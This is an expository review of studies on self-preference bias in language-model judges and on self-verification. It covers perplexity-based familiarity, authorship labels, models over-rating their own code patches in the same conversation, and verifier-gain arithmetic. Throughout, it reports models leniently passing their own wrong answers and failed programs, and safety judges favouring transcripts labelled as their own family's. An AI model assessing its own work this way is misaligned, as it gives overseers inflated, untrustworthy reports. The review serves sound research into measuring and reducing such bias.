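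A model writes by choosing words that it considers likely, so its own text usually has low perplexity when it reads that text back.

### Judges that overrate predictable text

The idea that this explains self-preference bias dates from 2024. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eight judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same request. The data contain 33,000 conversations with people's verdicts. Their measure is the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

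Bias = P(judge chooses its own answer, when people preferred it) − P(judge chooses the other answer, when people preferred that one)

GPT-4 chose the same answer as people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where people preferred GPT-4's answer (a rate of 0.945), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer (0.425). The difference, 0.520, is GPT-4's bias score, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two early open chat models, also showed clear bias, while the other five scored near zero or below.

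A judge that guesses scores zero on this measure, which is an advantage over simpler measures. But mistakes in the human verdicts can inflate the score of a model that usually wins. Suppose a model's answer is really better in 95% of pairs and people pick the better answer 90% of the time. Most of the model's recorded losses would be human mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with people on 99% of the model's wins but only 32% of its losses, giving a bias score of 0.67 without any favoritism. GPT-4 won 88% of its pairs, so human mistakes may account for some of its score of 0.520.

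To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by how much their perplexity differed for each judge, then compared the judge's choices in each group with people's. Four of the six judges they could test favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. All six had lower average perplexity on their own answers than on other models'.

If familiarity causes the bias, a judge should overrate any predictable text, including text by other models. Self-recognition wouldn't explain a preference for other models' text. To test this, the researchers separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For the same four judges, the relationship between perplexity and preference was similar in both groups, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

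The perplexity analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI's models did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Two of the four judges that overrated predictable text, Vicuna-7B and oasst-pythia-12B, showed little or no self-preference bias, so favoring predictable text doesn't always produce a measurable preference for one's own. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, but the data contained none of their own answers.

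### How much familiarity explains

Later studies suggest that familiarity is at most part of the cause. In *Who Judges Matters*, adjusting for the likelihood each judge assigned to the text reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though the paper does not establish whether likelihood was the cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared judges' preferences across answers in different languages, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity would account for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge also favored English over Chinese answers when the difference in perplexity was held constant.

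Pombal and colleagues compared outputs with similar perplexity, using nine judges whose token probabilities were available. Among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own incorrect programs as incorrect programs by models from other families. The ratio was only 1.03 for medical answers, and a test of instruction following showed no clear preference. However, a quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own outputs may have the lowest perplexity within it.

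When the same judges identified failed programs as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass them as to pass other models' failed programs, but only 0.72 times as likely when they did not recognize their own work. This could mean that recognition matters more than perplexity. It could also mean that judges are more likely to claim a program when they believe it works, and that belief would then explain both why they claimed it and why they passed it.

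Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in their story-ingredient test after controls, and they argue that familiarity should have produced one. Each model chose ingredients consistently enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a set 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so a judge's own sets should have been the most familiar to it. But the judges had written none of the sentences, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of familiar wording.

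Familiarity could also produce a preference that many models share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. After accounting for each writer's general appeal and each judge's general leaning, the models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), so a small self-preference remains possible. Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the calculations use public data. The five models date from 2024 or earlier.

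Żatuchin contrasts this with a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The models relied more on passages they had written themselves. A passage a model writes to help answer a question usually contains the answer the model already believes, so the model may favor it because it agrees with the content. The descriptions in Laurito's experiment all drew on the same facts, so agreement with the content had less opportunity to affect the results.

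### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate wording from content by altering the answers. They used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 4,200 words and four options per question. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and wrote a short reason for it. Each model then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

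DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, although it deserved 66%. The weaker models underestimated themselves. In a separate session, the researchers asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Where the judge's own answer was wrong, the answer it said it had written correlated at 0.63 with the answer it chose as better.

A judge's belief that option B is correct could lead it both to prefer the answer that chose B and to identify that answer as its own. As in the summary study, the preference therefore need not have resulted from recognition.

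The researchers then had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, such as "concealed" with "hid". The judges, especially the stronger ones, became worse at recognizing their own answers. They also became less likely to choose their own wrong answers over correct ones.

A clumsy synonym could make an answer worse, and the judge would then be right to like it less. But when judges that had written neither answer in the pair saw the same original and altered answers, the changes affected their preferences much less. Thirty human annotators also compared 500 answers before and after the changes, with five verdicts on each, and showed no preference for either version. Lower quality is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

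Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms worked by reducing recognition, but a loss of familiarity would produce the same results. They note that small changes to a text usually raise its perplexity more for the model that wrote it than for other models. Replacing two words would therefore make the answer less familiar mainly to the model that wrote it, whether or not that model could recognize the answer as its own. The experiment did not measure perplexity, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

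Results for four more judges suggest that explicit recognition is less important. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer when its own was wrong and how often it recognized its own answers across all pairs.

| Judge | Correct choice, original | Correct choice, synonyms | Recognition, original | Recognition, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
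| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mistral chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time, even though it nearly always attributed its own answers to the other model. It also improved the most after the synonym changes, while its recognition score barely changed. Self-recognition can't explain this preference, unless the recognition question failed to detect it.

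A test on code gave similar results. Another model rewrote the judges' incorrect programs in a different style without changing their output. With GPT-3.5 as the opponent, Llama-3.3-70B then chose correctly 55% of the time, up from 23%, while its recognition of its own programs stayed near 14%. These figures come from only about 22 programs.

Weakening judges' preference for their own answers also reduces accuracy when those answers are right. Across both right and wrong answers in the reading test, the synonyms improved accuracy for six of the nine judges but reduced DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 points.

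### When the judge rewrites the other answer

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its opponent's answer in the judge's own wording, keeping the meaning. This gave both answers the same style, which should have reduced the bias further if style was the problem. Self-preference rose instead, and the judges got better at picking out their own answers.

They argue that the two answers now differed mainly in what they claimed, so the judge chose the one it agreed with. The judge could also identify its own answer by working out which option it would have chosen. They call this cause "shared belief" and distinguish it from recognizing superficial features such as word choice.

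Shared belief explains why a preference remained, but not why it grew. If a judge separately favors familiar style and answers it agrees with, removing the familiar style should shrink its preference, so something else must have changed. For instance, when a judge paraphrases an argument whose conclusion it rejects, it may weaken the argument. The paper reports a quality check for the synonyms but not for the paraphrases.

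Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by having a third model rewrite both answers in the same style. According to Żatuchin's summary, this reduced self-preference bias by a third to a half. The reduction suggests that style contributes to the bias, and that the bias may have increased in the other experiment because the judge did the rewriting.

### Crossing choices with reasons

Mahbub and Feng also test cases where style and belief favor different answers. Suppose the judge originally chose option B and its opponent correctly chose option C. In the crossed version, the opponent writes the reason for B and the judge writes the reason for C. The judge must then choose between its original answer, explained in the opponent's words, and the answer it rejected, explained in its own.

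The three stronger judges (DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama 4 models) became more likely to choose the opponent's correct option when it came with their own reasoning. The two weaker judges (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) became more likely to choose their original wrong option when it came with the opponent's reasoning. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models favor their own writing, even when it contradicts their earlier choice, while weaker models are influenced more by their belief about which option is correct.

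A simpler explanation is that all five judges may have preferred the better-written reason. A strong model usually writes a more convincing reason than its opponent, so it would favor its own, while a weak model would favor its opponent's. Showing the crossed pairs to judges that had written neither reason would test this. The paper reports such a control for the synonyms but not here.

Roytburg and colleagues found a similar difference between strong and weak judges when they repeated the reading test with matched wrong answers from other models. Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answers 6.5 percentage points more of the vote than the matched ones, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave their own 6.5 and 7.6 points less. But a matched answer could contain a different wrong option, so Scout's preference may reflect its belief about which option is correct as well as its style.

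### Favoring a style and repeating a belief

A judge can choose its own wrong answer because it favors its own style or because it repeats the mistaken belief behind the answer. Only the first is a preference for its own writing, since it gives extra credit for wording regardless of what the answer claims. In the second case, the judge gives credit to whichever answer matches its belief, regardless of who wrote it or how it is worded.

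Any judge that answers the question again would repeat its own beliefs. A teacher without an answer key might solve a problem incorrectly, get 9, and mark every 9 as correct. If one of the unsigned papers were the teacher's own from years earlier, with the same mistake, it would also get full marks, even if the teacher didn't recognize the handwriting or care who wrote it.

If a language model chooses the same wrong option in eight out of ten fresh attempts at a question, then as a judge it will probably choose its own wrong answer about 80% of the time, even if that answer is written in a completely unfamiliar style. Roytburg and colleagues removed this effect by testing judges on responses with identical final answers, and some large judges still favored their own text.

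Paraphrasing an answer cannot remove the effect of the judge's beliefs, because a fair paraphrase preserves the answer's meaning, including its conclusion. Mahbub and Feng consider it implausible to eliminate self-preference completely, because a judge's verdicts would then have to be independent of what it believes is correct. They suggest trying to stop judges from relying too heavily on their prior beliefs. A judge that knows the right answer can use that knowledge to reject wrong ones, but if its beliefs are wrong, it may accept the same mistake from any model. This is why similarity between a solver and its verifier matters.

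Style and belief are harder to separate in open-ended work. In one example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explains that it can't see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 simply gives the list. People preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4's opening could be a stylistic habit, or it could reflect a standard that good answers state their limits. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may choose between similar answers by how well each follows the policies they learned in training. A paraphrase that kept the opening would also keep this possible reason for preferring the answer, and removing the opening would change the answer's content.

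## What changes when a model is told or shown that it is the author

Researchers can separate the effect of authorship from those of wording and belief by changing only who appears to have written a text. Some add a statement such as "you wrote this" to the judge's instructions. Others place the text in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn. They can do this even with text the model never wrote, because a chat transcript labels each message as the user's or the model's, and developers can put any text in the model's turns.

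### Labels that name the judge as author

Besides their blind test, Chae and colleagues ran an experiment with labels. For each of the ten judges, they selected 40 pairs of story-ingredient sets that the judge had rated almost equally without labels. Each pair had one set chosen by the judge and one chosen by another model. The judge then rated each set twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

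Ratings were 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale under the "own" label than under the "other" label. The true source changed ratings by only 0.02 points, and a false label affected them as much as a true one.

Compared with their ratings without labels, six of the ten judges scored sets higher under the "own" label and lower under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease, and Llama 4 Maverick gave lower ratings under both labels. On average across the ten judges' published figures, the "own" label raised ratings by about 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the effect was a penalty for work labeled as another model's.

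The labels didn't name a model because a name carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude seemed to favor itself and Gemini seemed to be biased against itself. A model may also not realize from a name that the text is its own, which could be why revealing authorship slightly reduced the bias in the medical rankings. But swapping labels reversed GPT-4's preference on one set of news summaries.

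Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals that the same ten models had written and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12 points.

### Code rated in the conversation that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested the effect of a text's place in the conversation. Models wrote patches, which are changes to a program meant to fix a reported problem, for issues from the benchmark SWE-bench. They then rated the patches for correctness on a ten-point scale, and the benchmark's tests showed which patches really worked. The ratings took place in three settings:

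- In a fresh context, the user presents the patch in a new conversation.
- In the same turn, the model writes the patch and rates it in one reply.
- In the next turn, the patch appears as the model's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with a statistic called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It compares every working patch with every failing one:

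AUROC = P(working patch rated higher) + ½ × P(ratings tied)

An AUROC of 1 means every working patch outscored every failing one, and random ratings would produce 0.5. Suppose two working patches get 9 and 8 and two failing patches get 5 and 3. The working patch scores higher in all four comparisons, so the AUROC is 1. If every rating rises by one point, the order stays the same and so does the AUROC. If only the failing patches rise by three points, to 8 and 6, the working patches score higher in three comparisons and tie in one, and the AUROC falls to 3.5/4, or 0.875.

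The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, but 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the next turn. A model choosing between a random working patch and a random broken one would be wrong about 1% of the time in a fresh context, 11% in the same turn and 8% in the next.

The AUROC changed because the inflation was uneven, with failing patches gaining more than working ones. An equal increase for every patch would have left it unchanged. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because a working patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. Whatever the cause, a threshold that catches most failing patches in a fresh context will let more of them through in the original conversation.

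The paper is inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4, but the caption of the corresponding plot describes GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. This matters most for the comparison with patches by another model, where the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same turn and the next. If the caption is right, that comparison also changes the rater, and the AUROC may have stayed high because Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to sway than GPT-5.

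Better evidence that real authorship matters comes from an experiment in which each model rated its own patches and those of the other models. Presenting a patch as the rater's previous reply raised its rating most when the rater had actually written it. The effect was much smaller, and often absent, when another model had written it. A general tendency to be polite about anything in an earlier turn would have raised the ratings of both kinds of patch equally.

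Without any cue about authorship, the models showed little leniency toward their own patches, according to the paper's online summary, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*. Pombal and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5 often passed its own failed programs. The grid averages over working and failing patches, which could hide leniency toward the failing ones. A reader of the summary also noticed that most raters scored GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and asked whether the ratings were very informative. Uninformative ratings would be hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99, which is remarkably high for reviewing code without running it. The drop in AUROC between settings is probably more informative than the exact values.

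Telling a model who wrote a patch affected its ratings much less than placing the patch in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues gave models a patch in a fresh context and said it was their own, said it was another model's, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The models were rating how harmful flawed patches were, so the effect on correctness ratings could differ.

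This finding conflicts less with the label experiment by Chae and colleagues than it appears to. Their 0.43-point effect is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and their 0.20-point effect for research proposals is about 2% of the range of a one-to-ten scale. Half a point in ten is 5%, so a label effect as large as the one for proposals would fall well within what Khullar and colleagues treat as small.

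They also tested multiple-choice questions. A model rated every option, chose one and then rated them all again. A larger gain for the chosen option would suggest that choosing it had raised its rating, while an equal gain for every option would suggest a general cause, such as seeing the options a second time. The questions included 1,200 on science and math from MMLU and 1,000 invented ones with no right answer, so knowledge could not explain a gain on the invented ones. Models tended to favor the option they had chosen, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than for code. The models had not written any of the options, and choosing a text may affect later ratings less than writing one.

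### Keeping an earlier answer

Showing a model its earlier answer can also make it less likely to change that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictional second model and asked for a final answer. They either left its first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

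The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer. Its confidence in that case was 21 percentage points too high, compared with almost exactly right when the answer was hidden, even though seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city.

When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, the difference disappeared, with rates of 33.2% and 31.3% in the two conditions. So repetition of an answer alone can't explain the effect. The result also suggests that a statement about authorship can matter a lot when it contradicts what the conversation implies, even if it matters little in a fresh context.

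Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The measure is:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for errors presented as its own than for the user's errors. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. For example, a model with that blind spot that recovers from 80% of the user's errors recovers from only 28.4% of those presented as its own.

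However, the two settings differ in more than apparent authorship. When a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, the model has something to reply to, but when the model's own turn already contains "The answer is 3", it can stop there because nobody has asked it to check. Tsui attributes the failure to training data, since common collections of example chats contain almost no self-corrections. The blind spot may therefore be a habit of not rechecking replies, rather than a tendency to judge the error favorably. Tsui limits the claim to a text's role in the conversation, because the experimental design can't separate that role from the text's position.

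### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no sign that models resist valid corrections to their own drafts. Such resistance would be expected if authorship made models lenient. The study used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters or including a certain word. The program, rather than a model, confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a small edit fixed the problem without breaking anything else.

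The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the original conversation. A model from a different family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation that presented the text neutrally as a draft response. The table shows how often each model rejected the valid edit.

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Rejected by the author | Rejected by the other model |
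|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% |

Author models rejected valid edits 5.1 points less often than the other models did (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). The four author models' rates are nearly identical, while the other models' rates vary fivefold, so the differences between families mostly reflect how strict the comparison model was. A strict comparison model could hide resistance by the author, so the interval may not rule out more than a small amount of extra resistance. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

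A fairer comparison would give the same model the same draft and edit twice, once in the conversation that produced the draft and once in a new one. An early pilot kept the judge constant but changed only the label. Two models accepted 44.3% of valid edits to a draft labeled as their own and 43.5% when it was labeled as another AI model's. The pilot covered only 11 drafts, and the models rejected many edits because the researchers had offered several that did the same thing.

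In 38 of 39 cases where an author rejected a valid edit, its stated reason was that the edit was inadequate or damaged something else, such as the rhyme scheme of a limerick. In the other case, the author said it preferred the original. Some of the objections may have been sound, since the program checked only the listed instructions. The stated reasons also may not be the real causes of the decisions.

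### Why the results differ

Leniency seems to depend partly on how easily the model can apply the criterion. A model can easily check whether a text is in capital letters, but it has to use judgment to decide whether a patch will pass its tests if it can't run them. In an example of the easy case, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned this planted answer 74.5% of the time, but its real, correct answer only 8.8% of the time. Yet Tsui found blind spots even on trivial questions, so a model may miss an obvious error unless something prompts it to look again.

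A proposed edit points to the possible flaw, whereas a model rating a patch has to find the flaw itself. Models can also be too ready to accept criticism. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer and gave the model opposing advice, its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as the rules of probability would justify. This tendency could lead models to accept most edits, whether or not they wrote the original. But it doesn't fully explain the lack of an authorship effect, because Gemma, given opposing advice, switched answers only 39.2% of the time when its first answer was visible, compared with 85.0% when it was hidden.

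Whether the model had actually written the text mattered for the code ratings but not for the labels. A model may find its own patch more convincing in the original conversation because the patch follows from its earlier reasoning, while another model's patch looks out of place there. A mistaken belief about the code can't fully explain this, since the same patches were rated far more accurately in a fresh context. Real authorship isn't enough either, because the drafts in the correction test were also the model's own and appeared in their original conversations.

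Stronger models may be less affected. Anthropic had Claude models score how safely an AI agent had behaved in transcripts that were all written by a small Claude model, which was not one of the judges. It told the judges that either Claude or another company's model had produced each transcript. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored transcripts labeled as Claude's, especially when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favored them by less than 0.2 points out of ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. Because the labels named a model, the model's reputation may have affected the scores. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 was among the judges that raised their ratings under an "own" label, and Guey and Bougault found no effect in models weaker than any of these Opus models.

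## How self-preference distorts measured self-verification

A model's leniency toward its own work affects both which of its answers it accepts and how good a checker it appears to be. Developers usually test self-verification by having a model answer a set of questions, asking it whether each answer is correct, and comparing its verdicts with an answer key. This test can make a poor checker look good or hide a model's real skill at finding errors.

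### Acceptance rates and verifier gain

Two rates describe a verifier. The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers that it calls correct, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it calls correct. Neither rate shows how much better the accepted answers are than the rest, because that also depends on the solver, the model that wrote them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore introduced verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a is the solver's accuracy, T the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate, then:

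Accuracy of accepted answers = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

Verifier gain = accuracy of accepted answers − a

Suppose a solver gives 1,000 answers and is right 60% of the time. An outside verifier accepts 95% of the 600 right answers (570) and 30% of the 400 wrong ones (120). Of the 690 accepted answers, 82.6% are right, a gain of 22.6 points. The solver then checks the same answers itself and accepts 98% of the right ones (588) and 70% of the wrong ones (280). Of these 868 accepted answers, 67.7% are right, a gain of 7.7 points. The gain is smaller because the self-check accepts more than twice as many wrong answers, which outweighs the few extra right ones it keeps.

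In practice, a system often keeps asking the solver for new answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 combinations of solver and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Verifier gain predicted the improvement well, and did so more accurately as the number of attempts grew.

The formula can still overstate the benefit of trying again when some questions are harder than others. If the solver in the example is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, its average is still 60%. But with unlimited attempts and the outside verifier, its final accuracy is 77.1% instead of the 82.6% given by the formula, because every hard question ends with an accepted answer, which is often wrong.

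### High scores on easy questions

Verification accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a more common measure than verifier gain. It can be very high on an easy set of questions even if the verifier misses most errors. The table repeats the example with a solver that is right 95% of the time and the same acceptance rates for both verifiers. The last column divides the gain by the largest gain possible, which is 40 points for the weaker solver and 5 for the stronger one.

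| Solver's accuracy | Verifier | Verification accuracy | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Outside verifier | 85.0% | 82.6% | 22.6 | 57% |
| 60% | Solver itself | 70.8% | 67.7% | 7.7 | 19% |
| 95% | Outside verifier | 93.8% | 98.4% | 3.4 | 67% |
| 95% | Solver itself | 94.6% | 96.4% | 1.4 | 28% |

On the easy set, the self-check has a verification accuracy of 94.6%, even though it accepts 70% of the wrong answers. It scores higher than the outside verifier, which catches more than twice as many errors. A program that accepted every answer would score 95%, higher than both.

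Self-checking can also inflate estimates of a model's accuracy. A developer without an answer key might estimate accuracy from the share of answers the self-check accepts. The self-check accepts 86.8% of the answers from the solver that is right 60% of the time, so the estimate would be almost 27 points too high. The outside verifier accepts 69%.

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns about high verification accuracy on easy sets and reports results for two ways of checking. When the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked its own answers by re-solving the problem, it accepted 91% of the right ones and 43% of the wrong ones. When it looked for errors without re-solving, it accepted 83% and 32%. At these rates, if 95% of the answers were right, re-solving would have the higher verification accuracy, 89% compared with 82%, even though it misses more errors.

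Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. In the example, it is 64% for the self-check and 82.5% for the outside verifier, whatever the solver's accuracy.

### Skill that a self-test hides

Suppose the two verifiers in the example are the same model, which accepts 70% of its own wrong answers but only 30% of another model's. A test limited to its own answers would suggest that it is bad at finding errors, even though it would be a useful checker for the other model.

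The blind spot Tsui measured is one sign of such hidden skill, since models failed to correct errors in their own turns that they corrected in a user's message. It also appears in commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot of the 14 open models by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), so the models must have been able to correct many of the errors they had left uncorrected.

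Moving the check to a new conversation removes the effect of an answer's place in the transcript, but may not make the check reliable. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing mathematical proofs, reports that a model checking its own proofs in separate calls still often missed subtle flaws. The developers switched to a more independent verifier. This is an observation from building the system, not a controlled comparison.

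### Checking within and across model families

To find out when verification helps, Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering math, logic puzzles, sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. The main analysis used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model checked its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Lu and colleagues instructed each model to act as a teacher grading a student's answer, without indicating which answers were its own.

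Models that solved more problems also had higher verification accuracy. But stronger models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and of wrong answers from other models in their family. They accepted a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. Self-verification produced the smallest gains, and verification across families produced the largest. Stronger solvers did not gain more from checking their own answers.

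Part of this pattern would appear without any bias. A strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong solver, while the other families include solvers as weak as Llama-3.2-1B. In the table above, the same outside verifier gains 22.6 points with the weaker solver but only 3.4 with the stronger one. The rise in false acceptance doesn't follow as directly from solver strength, but a strong model's remaining errors tend to come from harder questions and may be harder for any verifier to spot.

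The family labels are also imperfect. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the reasoning of its larger R1 model. In some "cross-family" pairs, both models therefore derive from Qwen, which could make checking across families look less useful than it is.

### Similar solutions

If verifiers favor answers that resemble their own, they should accept more errors from models that solve problems similarly. Lu and colleagues tested this with 12 models. They used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close each pair of models' solutions were on average. They left out self-verification, which would have given only one data point per model.

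Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when they were more similar to the solver, both within and across model families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear relationship.

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity by the probability each verifier assigned to the solver's answers, adjusted for how predictable each solver's text was in general. They report the same pattern with this measure. False acceptance did rise with this probability both across and within model families, but the gain fell only across families and rose very slightly within them.

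These correlations support choosing a verifier that solves problems differently from the solver, but they don't establish why this helps. Two solutions can be similar because they share a style or because they make the same mistake. Model strength may also matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, so two strong models may produce similar solutions and also make errors that are hard to catch. Comparing wrong answers that reach the same result through different reasoning would show whether similarity matters beyond the shared mistake.

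### Reasoning models that already check their work

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers train a base model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Post-training improved solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When the post-trained models checked their own answers, they rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones. They gained less from this self-checking than the base models did, but more from checking the answers of other model families, especially in the case of Qwen3.

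Higher solver accuracy alone would often reduce the gain from self-verification. With the example's self-check rates (98% and 70%), raising accuracy from 40% to 75% reduces the gain from 8.3 to 5.8 points. Higher accuracy would not directly raise the false acceptance rate, so something else must have changed, either how the models judged or which errors remained.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the stronger reasoning models gain little because they already check their work while solving. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already removed the errors it can find, most of those left for a second check will be ones it can't find. Its false acceptance rate would then be high even if it had no preference for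 its own work.

These models often appear to check themselves, but counting phrases doesn't measure whether the checks catch anything. A model can write "wait" and then repeat the same mistake. The explanation also doesn't account for the link between similarity and false acceptance when the solver and verifier are different models.

Applying the matched control of Roytburg and colleagues to yes/no verdicts could help separate this explanation from bias. The matched wrong answers would come from another reasoning model that also checks its work while solving. If the remaining errors are hard to find, the verifier should accept both models' errors about equally often. If it accepts more of its own errors, the cause could be bias or the model repeating its mistake.

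Another test would be to have a reasoning model answer without checking its work, then verify those answers in a new conversation with its usual reasoning. If it caught many errors, the checks it normally makes while solving would more plausibly explain its earlier low gains. If it still accepted its own errors much more often than matched errors from other models, those checks could not be the whole explanation.

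The effect of training probably also depends on what the training rewards. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then gave the quality of the self-assessment a weight of 24% in the reward, so that the model got a higher reward for admitting an error than for denying it. After this training, the proofs that the model rated best out of 32 attempts scored well above its average proof. The verifier that gave those scores came from the same line of training, so it may have agreed with the model partly because they shared standards.

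*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also found that training small models directly on self-verification made them better at checking both their own solutions and another model's. So reasoning training does not have to weaken self-verification, though it may when it rewards only the final answer.

### Own errors and hard errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making the comparison needed after Lu and colleagues' results. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average, about the same as in the worked example. Each model then judged the same set of wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation and without being told which model had written each one.

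A regression tested whether models were especially likely to accept their own wrong answers, after controlling for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each solver's errors were to detect. All six models showed this tendency. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when they had produced it themselves. For a model that would otherwise accept a wrong answer half the time, the lowest and highest of these ratios would raise the acceptance rate to 70% and 90%.

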